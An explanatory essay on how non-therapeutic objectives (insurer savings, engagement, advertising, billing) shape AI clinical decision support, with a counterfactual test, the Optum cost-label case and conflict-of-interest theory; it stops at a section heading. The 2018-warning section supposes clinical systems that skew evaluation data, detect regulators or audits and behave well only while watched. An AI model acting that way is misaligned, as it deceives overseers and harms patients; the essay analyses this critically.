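# Non-therapeutic objectives in AI-assisted clinical decisions, and the conflicts of interest they create for doctors and patients

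## How AI systems take part in clinical decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information, alerts or recommendations about a particular case. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s already helped doctors diagnose patients, choose treatments and assess the risk of heart attack by applying "if-then" rules that came from human experts. Machine learning has since let programs derive such rules from data, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions in ordinary prose.

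Developers build a learning system to maximise some quantity, called its objective. The objective may track the health of the patient who gets the advice. It may also be non-therapeutic, meaning that it can change the advice for a reason other than that patient's health interests. Examples include an insurer's savings and the time people spend in an app.

A non-therapeutic objective matters more in medicine than in most trades because doctors promise loyalty to the individual patient. The Declaration of Geneva, the World Medical Association's modern counterpart to the Hippocratic oath, makes that patient's health the doctor's first consideration. Doctors may also consider the hospital's budget, the progress of research and their own income, but only after the patient's health.

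### One consultation

In an invented case, a 54-year-old woman who feels well tries the blood pressure cuff at a pharmacy and gets 148 over 92. That is high if it persists, and several classes of cheap drug are acceptable as a first treatment. The open questions are whether she needs a drug now or a week of home readings first, which drug and dose to use, and how soon to check again. Software can shape even a case this ordinary at half a dozen points.

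That evening she asks a chatbot what the number means. The reply may prompt her to see a doctor that week, reassure her enough to wait a year, or give her the name of a drug to ask for. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor and 22% use them to get information about treatments. The reply can also draw on old lab results and how much she walks if she has connected her medical records and her phone's health data to ChatGPT, an option OpenAI offered to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Some people may consult only the chatbot. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and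 14% could not.

She does book a visit, where a nurse enters a second high reading. The medical record displays an alert, perhaps with her ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Someone chose the reading that triggers the alert and whether the doctor has to click to dismiss it. If the threshold had been slightly higher, no alert would have appeared, and a doctor running forty minutes late might not have acted on the reading.

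A patient mentions that she takes ibuprofen most days for a bad knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interact badly with some of the drugs that lower it, so the doctor asks an AI assistant about the case. An answer that opens with "consider stopping the ibuprofen" could lead to a different decision than one that opens with a drug and mentions ibuprofen in the last line, even if both contain the same facts. Doctors also ask these assistants about topics far from their own field, where they are presumably least able to notice a slanted answer. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries to one such assistant concerned non-surgical topics.

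The doctor then opens the order screen, types three letters and gets a list, with one product at the top and its dose and a 90-day supply already filled in. Changing any of this takes a few clicks. A prescription for an old generic will probably go straight through. A newer branded combination pill may first need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation. Another program may then compare the request with the insurer's rules, and so affect whether the patient gets the pill on time, gets it late or gives up.

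A fortnight later she writes to the clinic that she feels dizzy. Software drafts the reply and the doctor signs it.

In most of these steps a human makes the final decision, at least formally. In the prevalent model, as Lawton and colleagues describe it, the tool calculates and recommends a course of action, and the clinician decides whether to follow it after talking with the patient. Some other tools only present relevant information, while others deal with the patient directly and leave the clinician to approve or veto the result afterwards. Patients seem to want a human involved. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a survey in which 56% of patients would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, and 9% would want it to decide without a doctor's review.

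Doctors who review AI output do not always catch its errors. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues) cites a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of them containing errors. More than half of the physicians failed to catch and correct every error, and 35% to 45% sent erroneous drafts unedited. The study covered only one sample and one task. There is also evidence of the opposite tendency, which *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) calls algorithmic aversion: people with relevant expertise tend to reject a program's output in favour of their own judgement. These tendencies do not offset each other, because a doctor who approves drafts without checking them will pass on a slanted recommendation, and one who distrusts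 the program will reject good advice along with the bad. Doctors also never see the answers patients get from a chatbot on their own, unless the patients share them.

Lawton and colleagues add a point about blame. They ran mock consultations with working clinicians and actors as patients, and both groups took it that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. They warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing responsibility for choices that other people made upstream. (Their money came from the MPS Foundation, the charitable arm of an organisation that defends doctors against claims, so the worry is close to the funder's heart. It is a reasonable worry all the same.)

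### Where the objective comes from

The upstream choices include the objective itself, and people set it in several places.

A company building the risk score behind the alert needs records of past patients and an outcome to predict for each one, which engineers call the label. The label could be a heart attack or stroke within ten years. It could also be the cost of the patient's care in the following year, because insurers have complete records of payments, while no complete records of strokes exist. Cost would be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want to predict. The two labels rank people differently, since a woman who rarely sees a doctor costs little however ill she is. The developer picks the label, but only from what hospitals and insurers have recorded, often for billing.

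Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so as to make the average error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the recorded data on past patient $i$, $y_i$ is the label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, and $\ell$, the loss, is the penalty for a wrong prediction. By choosing $\ell$, the developer's engineers decide how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake.

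The same judgement comes back when somebody sets the alert's threshold, and here the arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that a patient has a problem worth acting on, $c_M$ the cost of missing it and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and count correct calls as free. Silence costs $p\,c_M$ on average and an alert costs $(1-p)\,c_F$, so the alert should fire when

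$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

The alert threshold is 10% if a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and 20% if it counts four times as much. A patient with a 15% risk triggers an alert only under the first setting. The weights in the formula can reflect only harms to the patient, such as a stroke after a miss or needless pills and worry after a false alarm. But $c_F$, the weight given to a false alarm, can also include the clinic's expense for an extra appointment, and the alert would look the same on the doctor's screen. The vendor usually supplies a threshold, and the hospital may change it.

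A chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The developer then tunes it with a reward, which is a score for each answer. The score may come from human raters, written criteria, or a second model that imitates the raters. A model that maximises doctors' ratings for accuracy may not do well on users' ratings of how much they liked the answer, and vice versa. The developer decides who rates the answers and what to ask them.

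Developers also train many versions of a model and release few, so the metric they use to choose among them is part of the objective even if it played no part in training. OpenAI, for example, works with hundreds of physicians on realistic health scenarios and on rubrics for judging responses, which cover accuracy, safety and whether the model refers people to professional care when it should. It reports that every GPT‑5.6 model beat GPT‑5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. The test appears to measure what is good for patients, but OpenAI both chose it and sells the models. OpenAI also decides how much the score counts against speed, running cost or popularity when it chooses which version to release.

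After a model is released, whoever deploys it can still steer it through a system prompt, a block of plain-language instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually can't see. A hospital or its vendor might use it to tell the assistant to prefer drugs on the hospital's formulary, its list of favoured medicines. The reason might be that staff know those drugs well and make fewer mistakes with them, or that the hospital gets a discount, and the instruction would read the same in either case.

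The organisation that deploys the software also has a business target, such as renewing subscriptions, avoiding readmissions or handling more requests per hour. Executives set this target with investors or customers in mind. It may not appear in the code, but it affects the product through the other settings. If users return less often after an update, a team responsible for return visits will rewrite the prompt or restore the earlier version, which can change the medical advice without anyone having decided to change it. A product can therefore have several objectives at once, and a carefully chosen label does not guarantee that the prompt serves the same objective.

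### Locked and online learning systems

Some systems stop learning before they meet a patient and others carry on. Hatherley calls a system locked if its developers have frozen its parameters, so that it cannot learn from new data after regulatory assessment or after it enters a clinic. An adaptive system keeps updating its parameters in use. Computer scientists call this online learning, and the simplest version changes the parameters a little after each case:

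$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),\, y_t\big)$$

The model receives data on patient $t$ and makes a prediction. Once the outcome $y_t$ is known, it shifts its parameters by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the blood pressure case, the woman might be a source of data as well as a patient, because an adaptive system could record which drug she got and her pressure six weeks later, then use both to adjust the model slightly before it advises the next patient.

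An "online" system in this sense is one whose parameters change during use, whether or not it is connected to the internet. A chatbot reached through a web browser can be locked, with parameters that stay fixed between releases, and an adaptive dosing program can run on a single machine in an intensive care unit with no outside connection. When a chatbot stores the fact that a user has high blood pressure and brings it up a month later, it has more text to work from, but its parameters haven't changed.

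In a middle approach, a developer collects records of use, retrains the model at intervals and releases a new locked version. Whose records are used for retraining depends on the rules on data. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on conversations that use connected medical records or Apple Health information, whatever setting the user has chosen. For other conversations, including a typed question about a blood pressure reading of 148 over 92, the user's training setting applies.

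Hatherley wrote in 2024 that only locked systems were then eligible for premarket approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. This concerns only products that go through such approval.

### How many doctors and patients use them

Almost everyone who counts AI use in medicine has some stake in the answer, and the figures differ more than the headlines suggest.

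*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half of physicians used AI daily in a survey published on 12 November 2026 by Doximity, a physician network that offers its own AI tools. An earlier Doximity report, based on two survey waves that ended in January 2026, had put daily use at 37% of 3,151 physicians. The increase is believable, but the exact level of use is less so because the earlier sample was not representative of the profession, as *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (eMarketer, 2026) notes.

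The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants AI to assist them without replacing them. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports that 72% of doctors use AI, up from 48% in 2024. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* puts professional use at "over 80%", but a chart in its *Physician AI sentiment report* labels the 81% figure "any awareness or use of AI", so 72% is the safer estimate of use. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which is close to the treatment decision.

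Thompson reports a higher figure from a survey by the pollster Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit that works on the cost of care. In the survey, 89% of 1,007 clinicians had used AI for work at least once in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 78% used it to gather information about medications.

Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians that carries advertising. The tool's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, though TechTarget notes that it did not fund the work. The query logs do not show what happened to the patients.

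The Pew Research Center is probably the most disinterested source on patients' use of AI, because it has no health product to sell. Its June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults (Kikuchi et al.) found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. Nearly all of those users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but their ratings measure satisfaction and are weak evidence of accuracy.

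OpenAI's counts are far larger because they are global. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) said that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million people, sent a healthcare prompt each week. By July, the company reported that more than 300 million people a week asked health-related questions. The two counts may not cover the same questions, so the growth is uncertain, and no outsider has audited either. OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish them because it also sells to healthcare providers. Its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) advertises clinical answers and agents that operate healthcare software for staff.

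Surveys of patients mostly cover software that patients open themselves. Alerts, order screens and insurers' programs are harder for patients to see. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports on a Pew poll in which 46% of respondents did not know whether AI had ever played a part in their care.

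## What makes an objective non-therapeutic

A hospital may tell its AI assistant to prefer formulary drugs for safety or to get a discount. To find out which reason explains the advice, one has to ask whether the advice would change if the discount ended.

That is a counterfactual test, and it works for any objective. Hold fixed the patient's condition, what she values and the options open to her. Change only what some other party stands to gain or lose from the advice. If the advice can change as a result, the objective is non-therapeutic. In symbols, let $a(c, v, O, s)$ be the advice given to a patient with condition $c$, values $v$ and options $O$ when the other party's stake is $s$. The objective is non-therapeutic if, for some patient and some pair of stakes,

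$$a(c, v, O, s) \neq a(c, v, O, s').$$

Suppose the drug's manufacturer ends the discount tomorrow. If the hospital keeps the instruction because its nurses know the drug's doses by heart, the instruction passes the test. If the pharmacy committee rewrites the prompt within a month, the discount was at least part of the reason for the instruction. The stake could also be data, staff time, a place in a hospital ranking or another patient's health.

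Researchers who study discrimination already run experiments like this. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a detail such as a name associated with one ethnic group. If the treatment recommendations match, the name is not the source of any bias. They warn that such experiments can underestimate the problem because few things are as easy to swap as a name. A financial stake, such as a discount, is even harder to swap because it does not appear in the patient's record, and an outsider who enters the same case twice cannot switch it off. For much clinical software, only the owner could run the test properly.

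### Errors, biased data and value judgements

Advice can be bad without serving anyone's interests. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, cite reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology often recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. The developers had trained it on hypothetical patients and on the opinions of a few experts for each cancer. That explanation doesn't involve anyone's gain, so if it is right, changing IBM's stake would not have improved the advice. The same goes for a program that diagnoses melanoma poorly on dark skin because its developers had few pictures of dark skin to train it on.

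Zhang and Zhang distinguish these data problems from bias that developers introduce themselves, either unknowingly or deliberately to serve some interest. The counterfactual test doesn't depend on intent. A team can build a product around its employer's revenue without any dishonest intent, and the advice will still change when the revenue does. Innocent errors can also come to depend on a company's financial stake, for example if it takes a week to fix the ones that lose it money but leaves the profitable ones in place for a year.

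Value judgements are harder to tell apart from outside interests, because a doctor can't recommend anything without some view of what is good for the patient. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper from a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School. One of the paper's cases is a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements, her eating has not improved in 24 hours and her weight is stable. The staff must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among the clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also disagreed, with answers ranging from forced feeding to respecting her refusal.

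Both groups of clinicians were arguing about what they owed the woman, so neither answer is non-therapeutic. But some of the models' answers mentioned liability. Avoiding a lawsuit serves the hospital, so an answer that would change if nobody could sue is non-therapeutic, even if it recommends the same tube that a doctor would recommend for the woman's sake.

Local values can also shape advice. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, Kohane argues that developers can and should tune models to differences between communities, and he describes a project that tests models in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States. This tuning doesn't serve an outsider's interests if the patient shares the local values. If she doesn't share them, the system has misjudged what is good for her, which is a different fault from serving an outsider.

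The test can also be reversed by holding everyone's stakes fixed and changing what the patient says she cares about. The advice should respond to that change. Basu (2026) observed in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that nobody had yet measured how clinical language models respond when patients state their values.

### A model with two terms

Patients usually assume that their own good is what the advice is meant to maximise. Kohane makes the point in a panel abstract, AMIA's *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, and adds that the values in an AI model may instead be those of the provider or a third party. A simple model covers the case where both are present. The system picks the option $a$ that maximises

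$$U(a) + \lambda R(a),$$

where $U$ is the benefit to the patient, $R$ is the gain to someone else on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the amount of patient benefit that the system will trade for a full unit of that gain.

Decision analysts can put numbers on $U$ with methods such as the standard gamble, described in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024). A person chooses between living some number of years in a poor state of health for certain and a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability $p$ and death otherwise. The utility of the poor state is the value of $p$ at which the person has no preference, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1.

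Take three invented options with $\lambda = 0.05$.

| Option | Benefit to patient, $U$ | Gain to other party, $R$ | $U + 0.05R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.78 | 1 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 0.65 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the system recommends A. With $\lambda = 0.05$ it recommends B. It never recommends C at any $\lambda$ while B is on the list, because B is just as good for the other party and better for the patient. Even without B, C would overtake A only once $\lambda$ passed 0.20.

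In general B displaces A when

$$\lambda\,(R_B - R_A) > U_A - U_B,$$

which in the example means any $\lambda$ above 0.02. Since $R$ never differs by more than 1 between two options, the inequality also caps the damage: the patient can't lose more than $\lambda$ on any one decision. So a small outside interest does nothing when one option is clearly best and takes over when two options are close. A medical reviewer who accepts any recommendation within 0.05 of the best one will accept every answer this system ever gives.

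Even a stricter reviewer probably couldn't catch this loss from single cases. Patients value the same outcome differently, and Yu and colleagues note that the usual ways of asking them are sensitive to framing and context, so few people could defend a claim that A beats B by 0.02. The loss still matters, because on this scale 0.02 is as bad as adding a 2% risk of death for someone in normal health.

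The effect is easier to see across many patients. Suppose $U_A - U_B$ is spread evenly between −0.10 and +0.10, so that half of the patients would do better on A and half on B. A system with $\lambda = 0$ recommends B to 50% of them. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and the same gains as in the table, it recommends B whenever A's advantage is under 0.05, which is the case for 75% of them. A quarter of the patients therefore get a recommendation that is worse for them, by 0.025 on average, but each of their charts looks fine on its own. To spot the problem, an auditor would need to know that the right share was 50%, and a real auditor would not have that figure.

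Yu and colleagues describe two real clinical situations with the same structure. An eight-year-old boy is below the 3rd percentile for height, makes almost no growth hormone and has a mutation that explains it. Treating him is uncontroversial. A fourteen-year-old boy at the 10th percentile has a hormone level that counts as low in the United States but normal in many other countries, and no known cause for his height. The specialist may doubt that little or no extra height is worth two years of daily injections, while the boy may want even two centimetres, and the insurer and the drug company have their own views. An outside interest could decide treatment only in the second case. Yu and colleagues put that case to the language model GPT-4 three times, telling it to take the viewpoint of the treating doctor, the insurer and the parents. These short instructions were enough to steer it. This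 is not quite the counterfactual test, because parents and doctors differ from insurers in what they believe is good for the boy as well as in what they stand to gain.

All of this can happen without anyone writing $\lambda$ into the code. For example, a clinic that counts its own staffing costs as part of the cost of a false alarm sets a higher alert threshold. Some patients then get no alert, though they would have got one if appointments had cost the clinic nothing.

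### Hard cases

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover the newer of two drugs, and the doctor's AI assistant recommends the older one because the patient can't afford the newer one. The assistant passes the test, because the insurer's savings changed its advice only by changing the patient's options, which the test holds fixed. The insurer's own program, which decided what to cover, has to be tested separately.

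A hospital may have two reasons to prefer its formulary drug, safety and a discount, either of which would be enough alone. Removing the discount then changes nothing, and the instruction seems therapeutic. This is why the definition says that the advice *can* change. The tester has to try other stakes, including a discount on the rival drug. If the hospital would switch to the rival for enough money, then money was already part of the objective, and this year it happened to favor the same drug as safety did.

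In the opposite case, the owner gains when the patient does. Suppose a clinic's bonus is proportional to how well each patient does, so that $R = kU$. The system then maximises $(1 + \lambda k)U$, which ranks the options in the same order as $U$ alone. The objective is still therapeutic, even though the clinic earns more from good advice. Real bonuses depend on something measurable, such as the share of patients whose blood pressure is below a target, so they stop being proportional to $U$ wherever the measure doesn't match the patient's health.

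Other patients cause a different difficulty because they can affect the advice in two ways. Their records are evidence about this patient, so if a drug harmed a thousand people like her, the system should advise her against it, and that advice is therapeutic. But the system may also weigh the other patients' welfare, for example by advising her to give up a hospital bed to someone sicker. To apply the test, one has to hold fixed what the others' records show about her and vary only what they would gain from the advice she gets. Giving the bed to the sicker person may well be right, but the advice is still non-therapeutic, because the definition classifies advice only by the reason for it.

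A change made for fairness between groups can also be in some patients' own interest, as a case from kidney medicine shows. Doctors use an equation to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Until 2021, as Yu and colleagues recount, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate according to whether the patient was Black, which was meant to make it more accurate. Hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race that balanced performance against equity. The change is in the interest of a patient who gets onto the transplant list sooner, but it is non-therapeutic for a patient whose estimate becomes slightly less accurate for the sake of equity.

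Some systems were shaped by their developers' interests long before the patient arrived. A locked model gives the same answer even if its owner's finances change overnight, so testing it at the bedside won't reveal that influence. We have to determine whether the people who chose the label it was trained to predict would have chosen a different one if they had had a different stake. That is hard to establish, as the best-documented case in the field illustrates.

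### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the tool as a product of the health services company Optum. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health, which is unusual for outsiders.

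The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fair version by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those flagged from 17.7% to 46.5%.

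The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients had $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, even among people with insurance, and to discrimination and distrust in dealings with doctors. Because of the gap, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will understate the needs of Black patients.

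The researchers also trained new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, and another predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost label and 26.7% under the health label. Doctors had the final say for most patients but corrected only a little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those among them with the most conditions predicted to flare up would have made it 26.9%.

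Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new label reduced one measure of the bias, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score, by more than 80%.

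This could have been a non-therapeutic objective or an honest but failed attempt to measure need. Zhang and Zhang list it among problems of unrepresentative data and recommend more diverse data as the cure. That diagnosis looks wrong, because the spending records were accurate and more of them would have reproduced the same gap. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier summary of the same research, locates the root cause in the objective function and traces it to the difference between what private actors in health care want and what society wants. On this reading, the software had not failed from the buyers' point of view, because it predicted cost, which was what they cared about.

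The full article is milder, calling the choice of label reasonable because the programme exists partly to reduce costs and sicker people do cost more on average. It also reports that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies build similar algorithms. This is only weak evidence that cost was a failed proxy for health needs rather than the intended objective, because hospitals and governments pay medical bills too. The manufacturer's willingness to change the label is better evidence. So is the way the programmes work, which is mainly by preventing crises, while increasing spending on things like primary care. A buyer interested only in savings should have wanted a prediction of *avoidable* cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, because total cost is a crude proxy even for potential savings.

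Buyers' interest in spending determined how accuracy was measured. The Society of Actuaries scored ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost. A product built to predict illness would have looked worse on that measure. In the researchers' experiment, the top-scoring patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the algorithm was trained to predict cost, but 12.1% when it was trained to predict health.

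The label was most likely a failed proxy that lasted as long as it did because most of the people who checked it had reason to care about spending. The counterfactual test would require showing that the developer would have picked a different label with different customers, and nobody has shown this. The remedy depends on whether the label was an honest mistake. If it was, pointing it out may be enough, and doing so seems to have helped a lot here. But an owner who profits from the slant would lose money by adopting a better label, and so has a reason to refuse it.

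### Two defensible answers to one backache

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* constructs a case in which outside interests shape the advice of two AI systems. A 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. A competent doctor could defend either recommendation, but the scan also brings the hospital revenue, and waiting saves the insurer the price of a scan.

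This example uses the model with two different values of $R$. Suppose the scan is worth 0.90 to this man and waiting is worth 0.91. If the hospital's system adds 0.05 to the scan, the scan scores 0.04 higher than waiting. If the insurer's system adds 0.05 to waiting, waiting scores 0.06 higher than the scan. The insurer's advice happens to be slightly better for him, but it is just as non-therapeutic as the hospital's. If his history had made a tumour slightly more likely, the hospital's advice would have been better, but neither system's reasons would have been any better or worse.

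The disagreement alone doesn't show that money influenced either system, though. Two systems with no outside interest could also disagree if one gave more weight to catching a rare cancer and the other to avoiding the worry and needless treatment that can follow a scan. One way to check for a financial influence is to pay the hospital a fixed sum per patient instead of a fee per scan, and see whether its system still recommends the MRI. The paper proposes labels that would disclose such leanings to doctors and patients.

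### The warning of 2018

Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, raised the possibility of non-therapeutic objectives well before chatbots reached the clinic. They discussed biased data, which was behind much of the worry about medical algorithms at the time, but added that the intent behind a system's design should also be examined. They took their examples from other industries. Uber built software called Greyball to predict which riders might be undercover officials, so that it could get around local regulations. Volkswagen wrote an algorithm that reduced its cars' emissions during emissions tests.

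Char and colleagues thought designers of clinical software could face similar temptations. Because quality scores affect a hospital's reputation and its payments, a designer might steer doctors towards actions that raise the scores without improving care. A system could also skew the data it supplies for public evaluation, or detect when regulators are looking. Without doctors knowing, it could raise profits for its maker or buyer by recommending drugs, tests or devices in which they hold a stake, or by changing where doctors refer patients. Char and colleagues also observed that the people who build and buy these systems rarely treat patients themselves.

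Magnus told The Stanford Daily that he worried most about intentional bias that serves the developer's interest. He gave the example of an algorithm that allocates intensive care beds according to patients' insurance status, and said that even his non-profit hospital faced pressure over costs. Stanford Medicine's *Researchers say use of AI in medicine raises ethical questions* (2018) summarises the argument that an algorithm's predictions bring a third party into the doctor-patient relationship and turn it into one between the patient and the health care system.

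The three-page article anticipated these problems but contains no case of a clinical system that had done any of this. Experiments on drug advertising in language models came later. The article's emphasis on intent also seems too narrow, because a label chosen for convenience can introduce a lot of slant without anyone thinking about it. The Volkswagen example remains the most relevant because it shows a problem with the counterfactual test itself. A system that can recognise an audit can give therapeutic answers until the audit ends, so a tester would have to vary the stakes in ordinary use, with no sign to the system that anyone is checking.

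### Kinds of non-therapeutic objective

Non-therapeutic objectives differ in who gains from them and in what a tester would have to change. The last column of the table applies each objective to the 54-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 148 over 92. The advice in that column is invented, but a doctor could defend it in every row.

| Kind | What the system maximises | Who gains | What to change in the test | How her advice might shift |
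|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Average or total benefit across everyone it serves | Other patients, the health service | What others gain from her treatment | The standard first drug, though another would suit her slightly better |
| Learning | What it can find out from each case | Future patients, the developer | How useful her result would be to the system | The less studied of two acceptable drugs |
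| Engagement | Return visits, session length, approval ratings | The company behind the app | Whether the company benefits from her use | Daily check-ins with the app before a visit to the doctor |
| Advertising | Income from sponsors | A drug maker and the platform that carries its advertisements | Which company pays | A branded combination pill at the top of the answer |
| Savings and billing | Lower spending, or more income per case | An insurer or a hospital | How the insurer or hospital gets paid | Fewer tests from an insurer's system, more from a hospital's |

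## When another party's objective becomes a conflict of interest

An objective is non-therapeutic if the advice can change to benefit someone other than the patient. A conflict of interest also requires a person or organisation with a duty to use its judgement in the patient's interest. Suppose an insurer openly uses a program to decide which scans it will pay for. This is not a conflict of interest, because its customers know the program is used to serve the insurer's interests and nobody has offered them medical advice. A conflict arises if a hospital builds the same program into its records system and its doctors take the output as advice about treatment. People who have promised to put the patient first are then following advice influenced by the insurer's interest in saving money.

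### The standard account

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement or actions on a primary one. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adopted this definition in 2009, and it appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee made small changes to a definition that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), which much of the writing on medical conflicts of interest uses.

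In treatment, the primary interest is the patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion, prestige and favours to friends or students. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the patient's welfare in a decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count, though it is not necessarily more corrupting than the others. The committee cites research suggesting that even small gifts may sway people's decisions without their noticing.

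On this account, the conflict is the risk of being swayed, so it exists whether or not anyone is. Professionals often object that others should judge their decisions and ignore their finances. Thompson (2009) replies in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that most of the people affected can't judge the decisions, and that those who can may do so only after the harm is done. Motives are no easier to check, since decision makers don't always know their own. The National Academies add that many clinical decisions are close, with plausible reasons on each side. In such decisions, a small outside interest can change a system's advice without anyone noticing.

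Thompson grades conflicts of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the decisions. The effects of a slanted ranking in an AI assistant could spread further than those of a drug company's free lunch for one doctor, because the ranking could reach the patients of every doctor who uses the assistant. Effective review by the doctor should make that conflict less severe. But Thompson warns that people held accountable for individual decisions can escape scrutiny for the cumulative effect of those decisions, and that a hospital's informal norms and policies can be influenced as easily as its doctors. The second warning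 applies to alert thresholds, which are one such policy.

The law professor Marc Rodwin thinks the Thompson definition blurred the clearer legal one. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), he writes that in law, someone has a conflict of interest when they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also an incentive or rival loyalty that encourages them to breach that obligation. He objects to replacing "obligation" with "primary interest", because that makes a duty look like one interest among others. He also objects to the word "undue", because regulators would have to show how much influence is too much before they could act.

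Rodwin also worries that the looser wording is too broad. Later writers have used it to count a psychiatrist's distrust of medication, a researcher's hope of tenure or a scientist's earlier publications as conflicts of interest. His narrower reading is useful for AI. Under it, a developer who tunes a model to catch rare cancers because she believes in early detection may be wrong, but her belief alone doesn't give her a conflict of interest.

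### Money, divided loyalty and disagreement

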